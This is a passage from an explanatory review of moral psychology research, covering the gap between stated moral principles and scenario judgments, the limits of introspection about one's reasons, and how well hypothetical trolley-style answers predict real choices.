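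Such errors are unlikely to explain the low correlation between the group averages. If the small number of values doesn't explain it either, the questionnaire and the scenarios probably differ in a more systematic way. In one scenario that might illustrate the difference, a separated parent learns that their three-year-old will spend a day at the home of the other parent's new partner, although the two parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The parent can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on the fun the child will have, or remind the other parent of the family's traditions.

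The third of these seems to stand for hedonism and the last for tradition. But a parent who cares a lot about pleasure or tradition might still propose a meeting because it is the most likely to settle the disagreement. People who ask for advice want something that works, and some values may lead to practical advice more often than others. The averages would then favour those values, whatever people had said on the PVQ-40. This would also help to explain why ten language models and the human participants had almost identical average choices, with a correlation of 0.99.

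### Liberals and conservatives

The widest gap between principles and scenarios appears in research on politics. In February 2022, the polling company YouGov showed 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States pairs of violations from the MFV and asked which was worse. In April 2023, it showed another 2,321 Americans pairs of items from the MFQ. Half chose the item they agreed with more, and half chose the one that mattered more to their moral thinking. Everyone saw six pairs and could also answer that the two were about the same.

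Researchers then used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how severe people with different political views found each violation and how important they found each MFQ item. The table gives the correlations between American groups, with 95% intervals.

| Groups | Concrete violations | MFQ items |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.95) | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.68) |
| Strong liberals and strong conservatives | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.91) | 0.05 (−0.43 to 0.54) |

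Liberals and conservatives largely agreed about which acts were worse, but agreed much less about which general principles mattered more. Between the strongest partisans, agreement about principles almost disappeared, while agreement about acts remained high. In Britain, the left and the right ranked the acts almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was lower between the strongly left and the strongly right, at 0.63, but those two groups together made up only 4.5% of the British sample.

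The violations and the MFQ items went to separate samples, so these figures compare groups and can't show whether a person's stated principles match that person's own judgments. For example, they can't show whether a conservative who says loyalty matters most is unusually hard on disloyal acts. The surveys do suggest that political differences in stated principles largely fail to carry over to judgments of these acts. If conservatives as a group value purity more than liberals do, but the two groups condemn degrading acts equally, then knowing that someone's stated concern for purity is typical of a conservative doesn't help predict their verdicts.

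Some of the contrast between 0.91 and 0.37 comes from how much the violations and the items vary. Suppose that a group's rating of each act is the sum of a part that both groups share and a part peculiar to the group. The correlation between the groups is then:

correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + peculiar variance)

If the peculiar variance is 1 and the shared variance is 10, the correlation is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the peculiar variance is still 1 but the shared variance is only 0.6, the correlation is 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38, even though the groups disagree by the same amount. The vignettes range from mild rudeness to serious cruelty, and people of every political view can see the difference, whereas nearly all the MFQ items describe something most people approve of. The estimated severities of the vignettes varied much more than the estimated importance of the MFQ items.

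This cannot be the whole explanation, because the differences between left and right were themselves smaller on the vignettes than on the MFQ items for care, fairness, authority and purity. For fairness and purity, hardly any consistent difference remained. Only on loyalty did left and right differ about equally on both measures.

Groups can also agree closely with each other while individuals disagree a lot. In *A Data-Driven Approach To Understanding Your Morality*, Over and Greenberg had 359 people each rate about 130 of 323 scenarios, such as one in which a lonely dog owner cooks and eats the dog after a car kills it. For most scenarios, the ratings ranged from not at all immoral to extremely immoral, though about 145 people rated each scenario and two of them at opposite ends are enough to produce that range. Over and Greenberg also fitted a separate model to each person's ratings, which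 gives better evidence of disagreement. For most people, about eight of fifteen moral considerations were enough to predict their judgments of new scenarios, but people differed in which eight.

### Abstraction and political identity

Both surveys used paired comparisons, so a lack of trade-offs cannot explain why liberals and conservatives agreed less about the MFQ items than about the vignettes. Two other explanations remain, and both may be partly right.

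The items may be so general that people think of different examples when they answer. On one MFQ item, people rate how relevant it is whether somebody showed a lack of respect for authority. One respondent may think of a child being rude to a parent, and another of a soldier disobeying an order in battle. They could give different ratings even if they would agree about both cases. A vignette gives everyone the same example, which removes this source of disagreement. If liberals and conservatives tend to think of different examples, their principles will look further apart than their judgments.

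People may also choose principles that suit their politics. Supporters of strict policing have a reason to say that authority matters, and supporters of higher taxes on the rich have a reason to emphasise fairness. Some researchers have found that changes in people's politics predict later changes in the moral principles they endorse, rather than the reverse. But a vignette about a girl who interrupts her teacher has no obvious connection with either party, so respondents have little reason to think about politics when they judge it.

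Evidence from people who answered both kinds of question gives this explanation some support. Among the 416 Americans who rated the vignettes, conservatism correlated with stated loyalty at 0.22 and with judgments of disloyal acts at 0.12. For authority, the correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.11. But for purity it was 0.21 on the MFQ and 0.23 on the vignettes, so the political difference did not shrink. The researchers who ran the later surveys found no such difference in judgments of the purity vignettes. They attribute the discrepancy mainly to their larger, representative samples and to their use of comparisons instead of ratings.

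If people needed time to align their principles with their politics, their quick choices should be less political than their considered ratings. In the study by Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues, quick choices were moderately less political for loyalty, authority and purity. But fairness had a stronger negative correlation with conservatism in the quick choices (−0.47) than on the MFQ (−0.30). Either people can align their answers with their politics in a couple of seconds, or liberals and conservatives differ in how much they care about fairness in general. The fairness result counts against the idea that political differences in stated principles come only from reflection.

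### The choice of vignettes

The results also depend on which acts the researchers chose. In the YouGov surveys, people judged purity violations about as severely as care and fairness violations, but Americans who compared the MFQ items put purity below both. People might care more about purity than they realise or admit. The purity vignettes may also be more extreme than the others. In the full set, one purity vignette describes a morgue employee who eats pizza off a dead body, while a loyalty vignette describes a man who secretly votes against his wife in a local beauty pageant.

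The researchers accept that either explanation could be right, since nobody can draw a representative sample of purity violations. To address this, they used many different acts for each foundation, which protects against one bad vignette but not against a whole set that is too harsh or too mild. The MFQ has a similar problem, since it is unclear how severe a violation people imagine when they rate a general principle.

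Another objection is that the vignettes are mostly unpolitical. The psychologists who wrote them avoided political content and references to particular social groups, which could have removed the cases on which liberals and conservatives disagree. The researchers who used the vignettes in the surveys see this as an advantage. They argue that liberals and conservatives would probably have disagreed sharply about abortion, but that party politics might have shaped those opinions, so the disagreement would have been poor evidence of different moral intuitions.

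That is a good reply if the question is whether deep moral differences cause political conflict, which the surveys were designed to test. It is less convincing as a reason to expect agreement on cases in general. A person who puts purity first on a questionnaire may well apply that principle to political questions such as abortion or drug use, even if it doesn't affect how they judge a man who eats a roadkill dog. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people about their principles, political questions and nonpolitical scenarios, with enough questions to score each person separately.

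## Whether people know what drives their choices

The correlations may also be weak because people don't know what their judgments depend on. Someone may honestly report that fairness matters most to them and still judge cases by something else. If so, better questionnaires and more scenarios would help very little, because people would still be reporting mistaken beliefs about themselves.

If that is the explanation, people should describe their reasons badly even when a researcher asks about choices they made minutes earlier. A stranger who sees the same choices should be able to describe those reasons about as well as the people who made them.

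### Reasons supplied afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, people pick a cause that seems plausible, much as an outsider would. On this view, their explanations are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

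In one study, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested that position had influenced them.

In another study, students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no difference to how strongly the extract affected readers, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. People who hadn't read the description predicted almost the same effect as those readers reported, so the readers seem to have relied on a general theory of what makes writing moving.

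Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though they add that they were bad at guessing which influences would matter. The position of a stocking is also an odd test of whether people know their own values, because it affects the choice but nobody would offer it as a reason. A shopper could be unaware of this effect and still know that they care more about softness than colour when stockings differ.

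Nisbett and Wilson also review an example closer to morality. In experiments by the psychologists Latané and Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses were present, but they persistently denied that the other witnesses had influenced them. Again, the presence of other witnesses is not a value that people could have listed on a questionnaire. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may have had a motive to deny that something so trivial had kept them from helping.

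### Verdicts that people cannot explain

Haidt's story about the brother and sister who sleep together comes from research on *moral dumbfounding*, which means sticking to a moral judgment without being able to support it. An interviewer argued against every reason participants gave for condemning the pair. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 80% of participants condemned them at first and 68% still did at the end.

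Royzman and colleagues doubt that these people had run out of reasons. Many readers don't believe the story's assurance that the siblings came to no harm. Once the interviewer has insisted that nobody was hurt, repeating the objection would make them seem rude or slow-witted, so they stop raising it but still believe it. Other readers think incest is wrong whatever its effects, which is a principle even if an interviewer asking about harm doesn't count it as a reason.

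Royzman and colleagues found that they could manoeuvre participants into showing all the usual signs of dumbfounding, which the participants later took back. When the researchers accounted for participants' beliefs about harm and their moral standards, the estimate of true dumbfounding fell to about zero.

Some evidence points the other way. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, quotes a follow-up study by Haidt and a colleague in which a distracting task made participants more dumbfounded but did not change their judgments. This fits the idea that the judgments never depended on finding a reason, but distraction could also make it harder for people to express a reason they do have.

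Even if dumbfounding is real, the correlation between people's principles and their judgments need not be low. Someone who says incest is always wrong and also condemns the siblings is consistent, even if they can't defend that principle to an interviewer.

Moral dilemmas provide a better test, because researchers can compare the rule that fits people's judgments with the rule people give. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) made this comparison in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, with about 5,000 visitors to a website. In their versions of the switch and footbridge cases, 89% said it was permissible to turn the train and 11% to push the man.

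Those two cases differ in several ways, so the researchers added a pair that differs only in whether the death is a means or a side effect. In both, a man can throw a switch to send the train onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person. In one version, that person's body stops the train, and in the other, a heavy object behind him does. When the death was the means of saving the five, 56% of people judged throwing the switch permissible, compared with 72% when it was a side effect. The doctrine of double effect predicts this difference.

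The researchers then asked people who had judged two matched cases differently to explain why. They accepted any answer that named a factual difference between the cases as the basis for the judgment, however unimportant the difference.

| | Switch and footbridge | Loop cases |
|---|---|---|
| People who judged the two cases differently and gave reasons | 597 | 68 |
| Left out because the answer was blank or added facts to the story | 267 | 45 |
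| Remaining people who gave a sufficient reason | 30% of 330 | 3 of 23 |

Most of the others said they couldn't explain why their verdicts differed, or they justified one by the number of lives saved and the other by the wrongness of killing, without saying why the two cases called for different rules. Even among people who had read some moral philosophy, only 41% gave a sufficient reason for the switch and footbridge verdicts, compared with 27% of the rest.

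These figures probably understate how well people know their own reasons. The researchers excluded many answers for adding facts to the scenarios, such as that people who walk along railway tracks are reckless, but some of those assumptions may have been the real reasons. For the loop cases, most of the 68 people gave their two judgments months apart, because hardly anyone judges such similar cases differently in a single sitting. Rehren's retests showed that people sometimes reverse their verdict on a dilemma within a week, so some of the 68 may have wavered and had no reason to report.

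Still, 70% is a large majority, so it seems safe to conclude that many people's judgments follow distinctions they have never put into words. People can't report a principle on a questionnaire if they have never formulated it, but they might recognise it if someone else stated it.

### Principles that follow verdicts

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed philosophers and other people the switch and footbridge cases in different orders. At the end, they asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing that death as a side effect.

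People were more likely to rate the footbridge and switch cases alike if they read the footbridge case first. The order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and it also affected which principle the philosophers endorsed. Of those who read the switch case first, 62% said that killing as a means was worse, compared with 46% of those who read the footbridge case first. When the order of a second pair of cases favored the same answer, the figures were 70% and 28%. Some philosophers had apparently reached their verdicts partly because of the order and then picked a principle to match.

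The order didn't affect which principle the non-philosophers endorsed, perhaps because they saw no connection between the abstract question and the stories. Lombrozo's participants didn't seem to adjust their principles to their verdicts either.

More thought does not seem to reduce order effects. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made philosophers wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario. The order effects were no smaller as a result, and they were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

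These results support Haidt's view that reasoning often comes after the verdict. But they don't explain weak correlations very well, because a principle chosen to fit a verdict should agree with it. The people whose principles and verdicts could differ are the non-philosophers, who did not seem to be inventing principles to justify themselves.

People will also defend moral positions they never took. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about current issues such as government surveillance of e-mail. The researchers then asked each person to read three of the statements aloud and explain the ratings. Two of the three now meant the opposite, because a slip with the original wording had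 stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page, exposing the reversed statements underneath.

Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals. Of all participants, 69% missed at least one of their two, and 53% clearly argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who had rated general principles missed about as many reversals as those who had rated concrete issues, and people who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than others. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal if their original rating had been extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals when that rating was at the very end of the scale.

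Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used a similar trick in two experiments and found that people's political attitudes stayed changed afterwards (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*).

If a person can argue fluently for either side, their arguments are poor evidence of why they chose a rating. But Hall and colleagues did not test whether the original ratings were wrong. A participant who saw their own mark next to a statement may have trusted the form over their memory, as most people would if they didn't suspect a trick. The experiment casts more doubt on the explanations people give in interviews than on their questionnaire ratings.

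### Reports on a hundred choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each consideration had counted in a person's choices and then checked the person's own estimate against it, which none of the experiments above did. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies and analysed the answers of about 240 in each. Every participant made 100 choices between two options that varied on nine attributes. In two studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the other, they were real films with ratings for attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked.

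After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and computed a profile correlation for each person between their nine reported and nine estimated weights. The table gives the averages.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
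| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Only the three attributes with the most weight | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Strangers who saw the choices | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

About half of the participants in the studies of homes chose by a single attribute, as did 15% of those in the film study. These participants could get a correlation of 1 just by naming that attribute, so the researchers also calculated the averages without them. The correlations for the three most important attributes show that people knew more than just which attributes they had ignored, although less so for films.

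These results are much better than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more.

One reason for the pessimism is that studies in the 1970s and 1980s found less self-knowledge. Those studies assumed that everyone gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the option's score on that attribute and adds up the results. Only 40% of the participants in the new studies chose that way. The others took shortcuts. Some used a single attribute, some counted several attributes equally, and some noted only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much.

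A wrong assumption about how somebody chooses can make a correct report look mistaken. Suppose a renter compares homes only on commute, rent and size, counts the three equally, and notices only which home is better on each. To her, a commute that is five minutes shorter counts as much as one that is 40 minutes shorter. A model in which 40 minutes count eight times as much as five will fit her choices badly, and might estimate her weights as 0.5 for commute, 0.3 for rent and 0.2 for size. If she truthfully reports equal weights for the three, the model's error reduces the correlation between her report and the estimates, over all nine attributes, from 1 to 0.91. Random error in the estimates will lower it further.

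Morris and colleagues avoided much of this by finding the method that best fitted each person's choices. Any remaining errors in their models probably make people look less accurate than they are. People were worse at describing the method itself. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

### Introspection or inference

A high correlation between people's stated preferences and their choices does not by itself refute Nisbett and Wilson, who accept that people can be right about their reasons by luck or by inference. A renter might conclude that she cares about rent because she notices that she keeps picking the cheaper home, or because she assumes that everybody cares about rent.

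To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each new participant all the choices an earlier participant had made and asked them to estimate that person's weights. These observers earned more money for better estimates, while the people who had made the choices were paid nothing extra for accuracy. If people learn their weights only by watching what they choose or from common knowledge, the observers should have done just as well as the people who made the choices.

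The observers did clearly worse, as the last row of the table shows. For homes, people's reports of their own weights explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. This also eases the worry that profile correlations can be high just because most people want similar things. An observer would know what most renters want, so shared preferences can't explain why the observers did worse.

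People's accuracy about what drives their choices could still come from private knowledge other than introspection. A person may remember choosing a flat last year, or have a theory that they hate small rooms. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. The source matters little for anyone trying to learn people's values, provided that the reports contain information an outsider couldn't get from the choices alone.

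People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Part of that spread must be noise, because each correlation uses only nine attributes. None of the many personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted who would be accurate. Even people's ratings of their own self-insight didn't, so researchers can't identify people with good self-knowledge by asking them how well they know themselves.

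### Fewer choices

Making a hundred choices in a row may lead people to adopt a simple rule, which is then easy to report. Morris and colleagues also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Cash and Oppenheimer's Knowledge of Weights method avoids the first problem by using only 14 choices, each among three options with six attributes. Participants are then instructed to divide 100% among the attributes according to how much each influenced the choices they just made, not how important each seems to them now.

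Cash and Oppenheimer computed between-person correlations, so their figures are not directly comparable with the profile correlations for homes and films. For imaginary homes to buy, the correlations between stated and estimated weights averaged 0.54 in one session and 0.53 in a second session a day or two later. In a second study, the averages were 0.48 to 0.51 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners. For songs, the average was 0.39.

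These correlations look moderate partly because the method can't produce very high ones. Fourteen choices give only rough estimates of a person's weights. When the researchers simulated participants with perfect self-knowledge, who chose exactly as their stated weights implied, the correlations averaged only 0.59 to 0.65. Real participants' correlations were about four-fifths as high.

There was more room for improvement on another measure, how often the stated and estimated weights predicted different choices. They did so in 14% to 17% of cases for real people, compared with 6% to 7% for the simulated participants. With random choices, the figure would have been about 67%.

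The estimated weights were also much less stable than the stated ones. When people were tested again a day or two later, their stated weights correlated 0.76 on average with their earlier ones, while the weights estimated from their choices correlated only 0.47. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that the second figure would have been 0.75 if people had chosen in the second session exactly as their first-session preferences implied. Much of the instability therefore came from people applying their preferences inconsistently, which can happen even when they know roughly what they care about.

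The most discouraging result comes from a study of food choices. In *What You Bring to the Table*, an undergraduate thesis (Farber, 2026), 471 people each made 27 choices between two foods that varied on nine attributes, and also ranked the attributes explicitly. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, compared with the 11.1% expected if they had picked one at random.

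Twenty-seven choices are few for this purpose. In simulations before their studies, Morris and colleagues found that they needed a large number of choices to measure nine weights accurately for each person. Farber could not identify any systematic strategy for 53.8% of the participants, so for many of them the supposed top attribute may have been little more than a guess. Matching only the top attribute is also a strict test, since a person who swaps their top two attributes fails it even if the two are almost equally important. But if people had known their priorities well, even a crude measure should have found more matches than chance. Either the choices contained almost no information about individual priorities, or people know much less about how they choose food than about how they choose homes.

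### From homes to moral cases

The studies of homes and films make it hard to argue that people are generally ignorant of what drives their choices. But they don't show that people know what drives their moral judgments, and moral self-knowledge might be worse for several reasons.

The most important difference between the two studies may be that Morris and colleagues laid out the attributes of the homes in a table, so participants only had to say how much each had counted. In the study by Hauser and colleagues, people had to work out for themselves how two stories differed. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people notice an attribute's influence less when nobody lists it. A fairer comparison would give people a list of differences between the switch and footbridge cases, such as physical contact and whether the death is a means of saving the others, and ask how much each one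 mattered.

People may also be less willing to recognise or admit what influences their moral choices. Someone who favours attractive or wealthy patients has a reason to overlook it, while few people choosing a home are ashamed of wanting a large kitchen. Morris and colleagues mention this problem for social choices in general.

The older and newer findings conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied influences that nobody would defend as reasons, such as the position of a stocking, while Morris and colleagues studied considerations that people deliberately weigh. Both kinds of influence affect moral judgments. A person may know that they care about the number of lives saved but not that reading the footbridge case first made them stricter about the switch case. Unnoticed influences like this add noise to scenario responses, but the person's report about the number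 of lives can still be right.

The reports on homes and films also concerned the same attributes that people had just been choosing between. Most studies of moral preferences are a much harder test, because they compare broad principles with cases that respondents may not connect with them. Someone could accurately describe how they judged 20 stories about lying and still give a different answer when asked how much honesty matters in general. The correlation between stated principles and judgments would then be low even though people knew the reasons for their judgments.

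The kidney studies, which estimated each person's weights from their choices, already have most of what a moral version of the experiment would need. A new study could ask participants before they choose how much each feature of the patients should count, and afterwards how much it did count. Observers could estimate the same weights from the choices.

If people's reports after choosing matched their choices but their earlier general answers did not, the weak correlations would be due to the general questions, not poor self-knowledge. If the later reports were no more accurate than the observers' estimates, Nisbett and Wilson would be right about moral choices, though they seem to have been too pessimistic about homes and films.

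## Whether scenario answers match real conduct

An answer to a moral scenario is only something a person says, though researchers who compare such answers with stated principles often treat the answers as behaviour and the principles as mere talk. In Huang and colleagues' *Knowing But Not Doing*, the "doing" consisted of picking one of four written options. If scenario answers have little to do with how people act, a mismatch between those answers and stated principles is no evidence that the principles are the worse guide to conduct.

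Scenario responses could match conduct on average, so that about as many people perform an act as say they would. They could also match person by person, so that the people who favour an act in a scenario are the ones who perform it. Most experiments gave the scenario to one group and the real choice to another, so only the averages can be compared.

### Money or another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to another person. Spending the full £1 prevented the shock, and spending nothing ensured the strongest one. A random draw at the end multiplied their remaining money by up to ten. Participants had already met the other person, who was secretly working for the researchers, and had felt a mild sample shock themselves. After each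 decision, they watched a video of the person's hand reacting, which they believed was live. Another 26 people read a short description of an experiment like this and said what they would do.

The people with real money kept £12.52 on average, and the readers said they would keep £1.53. Everyone in the real version kept something, while 7% of the readers said they would. Of 88 other people asked to predict the result, 74% expected people to be kinder when the shocks were real.

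The two versions differed in the decisions people made, as well as in whether the money and shocks were real. The readers chose once whether to spend the £20 on stopping all the shocks or keep it, while the people with real money made 20 small decisions. FeldmanHall and colleagues therefore tried three fuller imaginary versions, and people kept more money in each than in the one before. In the fullest, 15 people met the other person, felt the sample shock and went through all 20 rounds; only the money and shocks were imaginary. They kept almost exactly as much as the people with real money.

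Imaginary choices can therefore match average conduct, at least when the setting is nearly identical to the real one. But most moral scenarios are a few sentences long and leave out nearly everything these participants saw and felt.

### A virtual footbridge and a real quiz

Virtual reality lets researchers simulate a killing without hurting anyone. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) had 20 people stand on a virtual footbridge behind a large man while a trolley approached five people on the track. They could push him off with a joystick. Another 20 people read the footbridge case among nine other dilemmas. In virtual reality, 70% pushed the man, while 20% of the readers called pushing him acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In a second study, with 60 members of the public, 63% of those in virtual reality pushed him, while 10% of the readers approved of pushing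 him and 10% said they would do it.

Some of this gap may come from how the virtual dilemma was staged. A voice told people on the virtual bridge that they could save the five by pushing the man, and that if they were going to push him, they should do it now. They also knew that nobody would die, so a virtual push may be more like a move in a game than a killing. However, experience with video games did not predict who pushed, and in the first study heart rates rose by about five beats per minute among people in the virtual dilemma but not among those who read it. These results suggest that people took the situation seriously, but not that they would push a real man.

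In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) lowered the stakes so that the harm could be real. They ran a quiz for 202 people, some as players and some as audience. Once six players had earned a £10 prize, the experimenter threatened to knock five of them out. Selected participants could press a button that would save the five but knock out the sixth. The researchers carried out one of these decisions, chosen at random.

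Of the people who had the button, about 78% pressed it. Only about 57% of the observers who took a side said that the person with the button should press it. On a scale from 1 ("definitely wrong") to 9 ("definitely right"), those who had the button rated pressing it at 4.2 on average, slightly closer to wrong than to right. Many of them must have pressed it even though they were reluctant to call that right.

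Who held the button also affected judgments differently in the imaginary and real situations. When Gold and colleagues described an imaginary game show with prizes of £200,000, people were more likely to say that an audience member should press the button than that a contestant should. But observers of the real quiz favoured pressing in 67% of cases when a player had the button and 47% when an audience member did. The prizes differed too, but the reversal makes it risky to assume that a pattern found in stories will hold in a real situation with the same structure.

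### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether scenario answers match real conduct, both person by person and on average. Belgian students first rated ten trolley-style dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw a shock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter said the five would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas and then only imagined the situation with the mice.

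In the real version, 16% of the students chose not to shock the single mouse, compared with 34% in the imaginary one. People were again more willing to cause harm for a greater good than the hypothetical answers suggested. But *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019) cites an earlier experiment by the same researchers that found the opposite. Its participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead.

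| Choice | Hypothetical version | Real or virtual version |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping money instead of preventing shocks, out of £20 | £1.53 | £12.52 |
| Pushing the man off the bridge, first study | 10% | 70% |
| Pushing the man off the bridge, second study | 10% | 63% |
| Shocking one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% |
| Taking one child's meal to save five meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
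| Taking one child's meal to save five meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Researchers who wanted to correct hypothetical answers for this gap wouldn't know which way to adjust them. Bostyn and Roets (2019) suggest in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that the meals were a different kind of case. Nobody would have donated them without the experiment, so the children gained overall whatever the participants did, and the effects were weeks and a continent away. That may be right, but then researchers can't assume that a result about one kind of harm holds for another.

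The result that attracted most attention was how well individual students' ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted their choices. Students who approved more of sacrificing one to save many were more likely to say they would shock the single mouse, with an odds ratio of 2.14. (An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the ratings did not help to predict the choice.) For the real decision, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Bostyn and Roets equate 2.14 with a correlation of roughly 0.21, and the same conversion gives about 0.08 for 1.35. However, students who approved more of such sacrifices doubted their real decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it.

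### Objections and replies

In a published commentary, Evans and Brandt found no significant difference between the two associations, 2.14 and 1.35. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval for the real decision of about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. The experiment is therefore compatible both with no link between dilemmas and conduct and with a link as strong as the one for the imaginary choice.

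Bostyn and Roets accept the criticism and call their study far from conclusive on this point. They say it had too few participants to test whether dilemmas predict hypothetical choices better than real ones, because they had designed it to detect a link with the real decision. They calculate that, given the data, the hypothesis that dilemmas predict hypothetical choices better is only about 1.5 times more credible than the hypothesis of no difference.

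Each student also made only one real decision, which can reveal little about a person. Suppose that willingness to redirect harm follows a bell curve and that everyone above a certain level presses the button. If 84% press it, even a perfect measure of willingness would correlate with the decision at only about 0.66, because a yes or no doesn't show how willing each person was. Random variation in the decision would lower the correlation further, as it does for any unreliable measure.

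The students who imagined the mice seem to have done so straight after rating the dilemmas, in the same written format, while those who made the real decision did so a week or two later in a different setting. The delay alone could have weakened the link between ratings and decisions. Most of the ten dilemmas also involved harming someone directly, as in the footbridge case, while the mouse decision was closer to the switch case. Bostyn and colleagues reply that the one switch-type dilemma did not predict the decision any better, but a single dilemma, like a single decision, is weak evidence.

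Colman and colleagues doubt that the students believed the shocks were real. Only 12 said afterwards that they had been completely certain no shock would come, but the students' average estimate of the chance of no shock was 55%. They answered after the timer had run out without a shock, so hindsight may have raised the figure. Leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results, and most students reported feeling very uncomfortable.

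Plunkett and Greene (2019) made two objections in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*. One concerned the students' ratings of both options in each dilemma, sacrificing the one and letting the others come to harm. Subtracting one rating from the other gave a score that was linked to the real decision, but with only marginal statistical significance. Bostyn and Roets replied that the subtraction discards information and that their original analysis already included both ratings. They added that a small link would hardly change their conclusion that dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

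Plunkett and Greene also argue that trolley dilemmas are meant to reveal what makes the same people judge two cases differently, such as the switch and the footbridge, and were never meant to show how people differ. This argument defends much of the research on trolleys, but not the use of scenarios to measure a particular person's values, which depends on differences between people.

### Shocking people

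Bostyn and others later ran two studies in which human volunteers received real shocks, so the participants had no reason to doubt the harm. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or to give it to a third person instead. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict the decision. The paper calls the link moderate, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls it "only very modest". The sample was four times as large as in the mouse experiment, so this is better evidence that the link exists but is not strong.

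The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. According to Bostyn, a person's first decision did not predict their second. This is compatible with two-thirds repeating their choice. If, in each round, four in five people choose the same option, about two-thirds will make the same choice twice even if their two decisions are unrelated.

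If one real decision doesn't predict the next, we shouldn't expect a questionnaire to predict either of them well. But the switching was not random error, because the second choice followed the first and many participants thought it unfair for the same people to suffer twice. A scenario that leaves out the earlier choice poses a different moral problem, even if the number of people and the strength of the shocks are the same.

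### Many dilemmas and many coin flips

Researchers can reduce the noise by collecting many observations of both scenario answers and real conduct. For the scenarios, one group used the *CNI model*, which separates dilemma responses into sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

To tell these three influences apart, researchers use four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a hospital director is responsible for a student with a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can give her a medicine that will stop the virus from spreading but will kill her, which a norm forbids. In the other two, the director can send her home for treatment, as a norm of care requires, which will save her life but may spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps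 in the other. The last column gives an invented person's chance of acting.

| Possible act | Virus | Benefits exceed costs? | Norm | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the medicine | Deadly | Yes | Forbids it | 0.44 |
| Give the medicine | Cramps | No | Forbids it | 0.14 |
| Send her home | Cramps | Yes | Requires it | 0.79 |
| Send her home | Deadly | No | Requires it | 0.49 |

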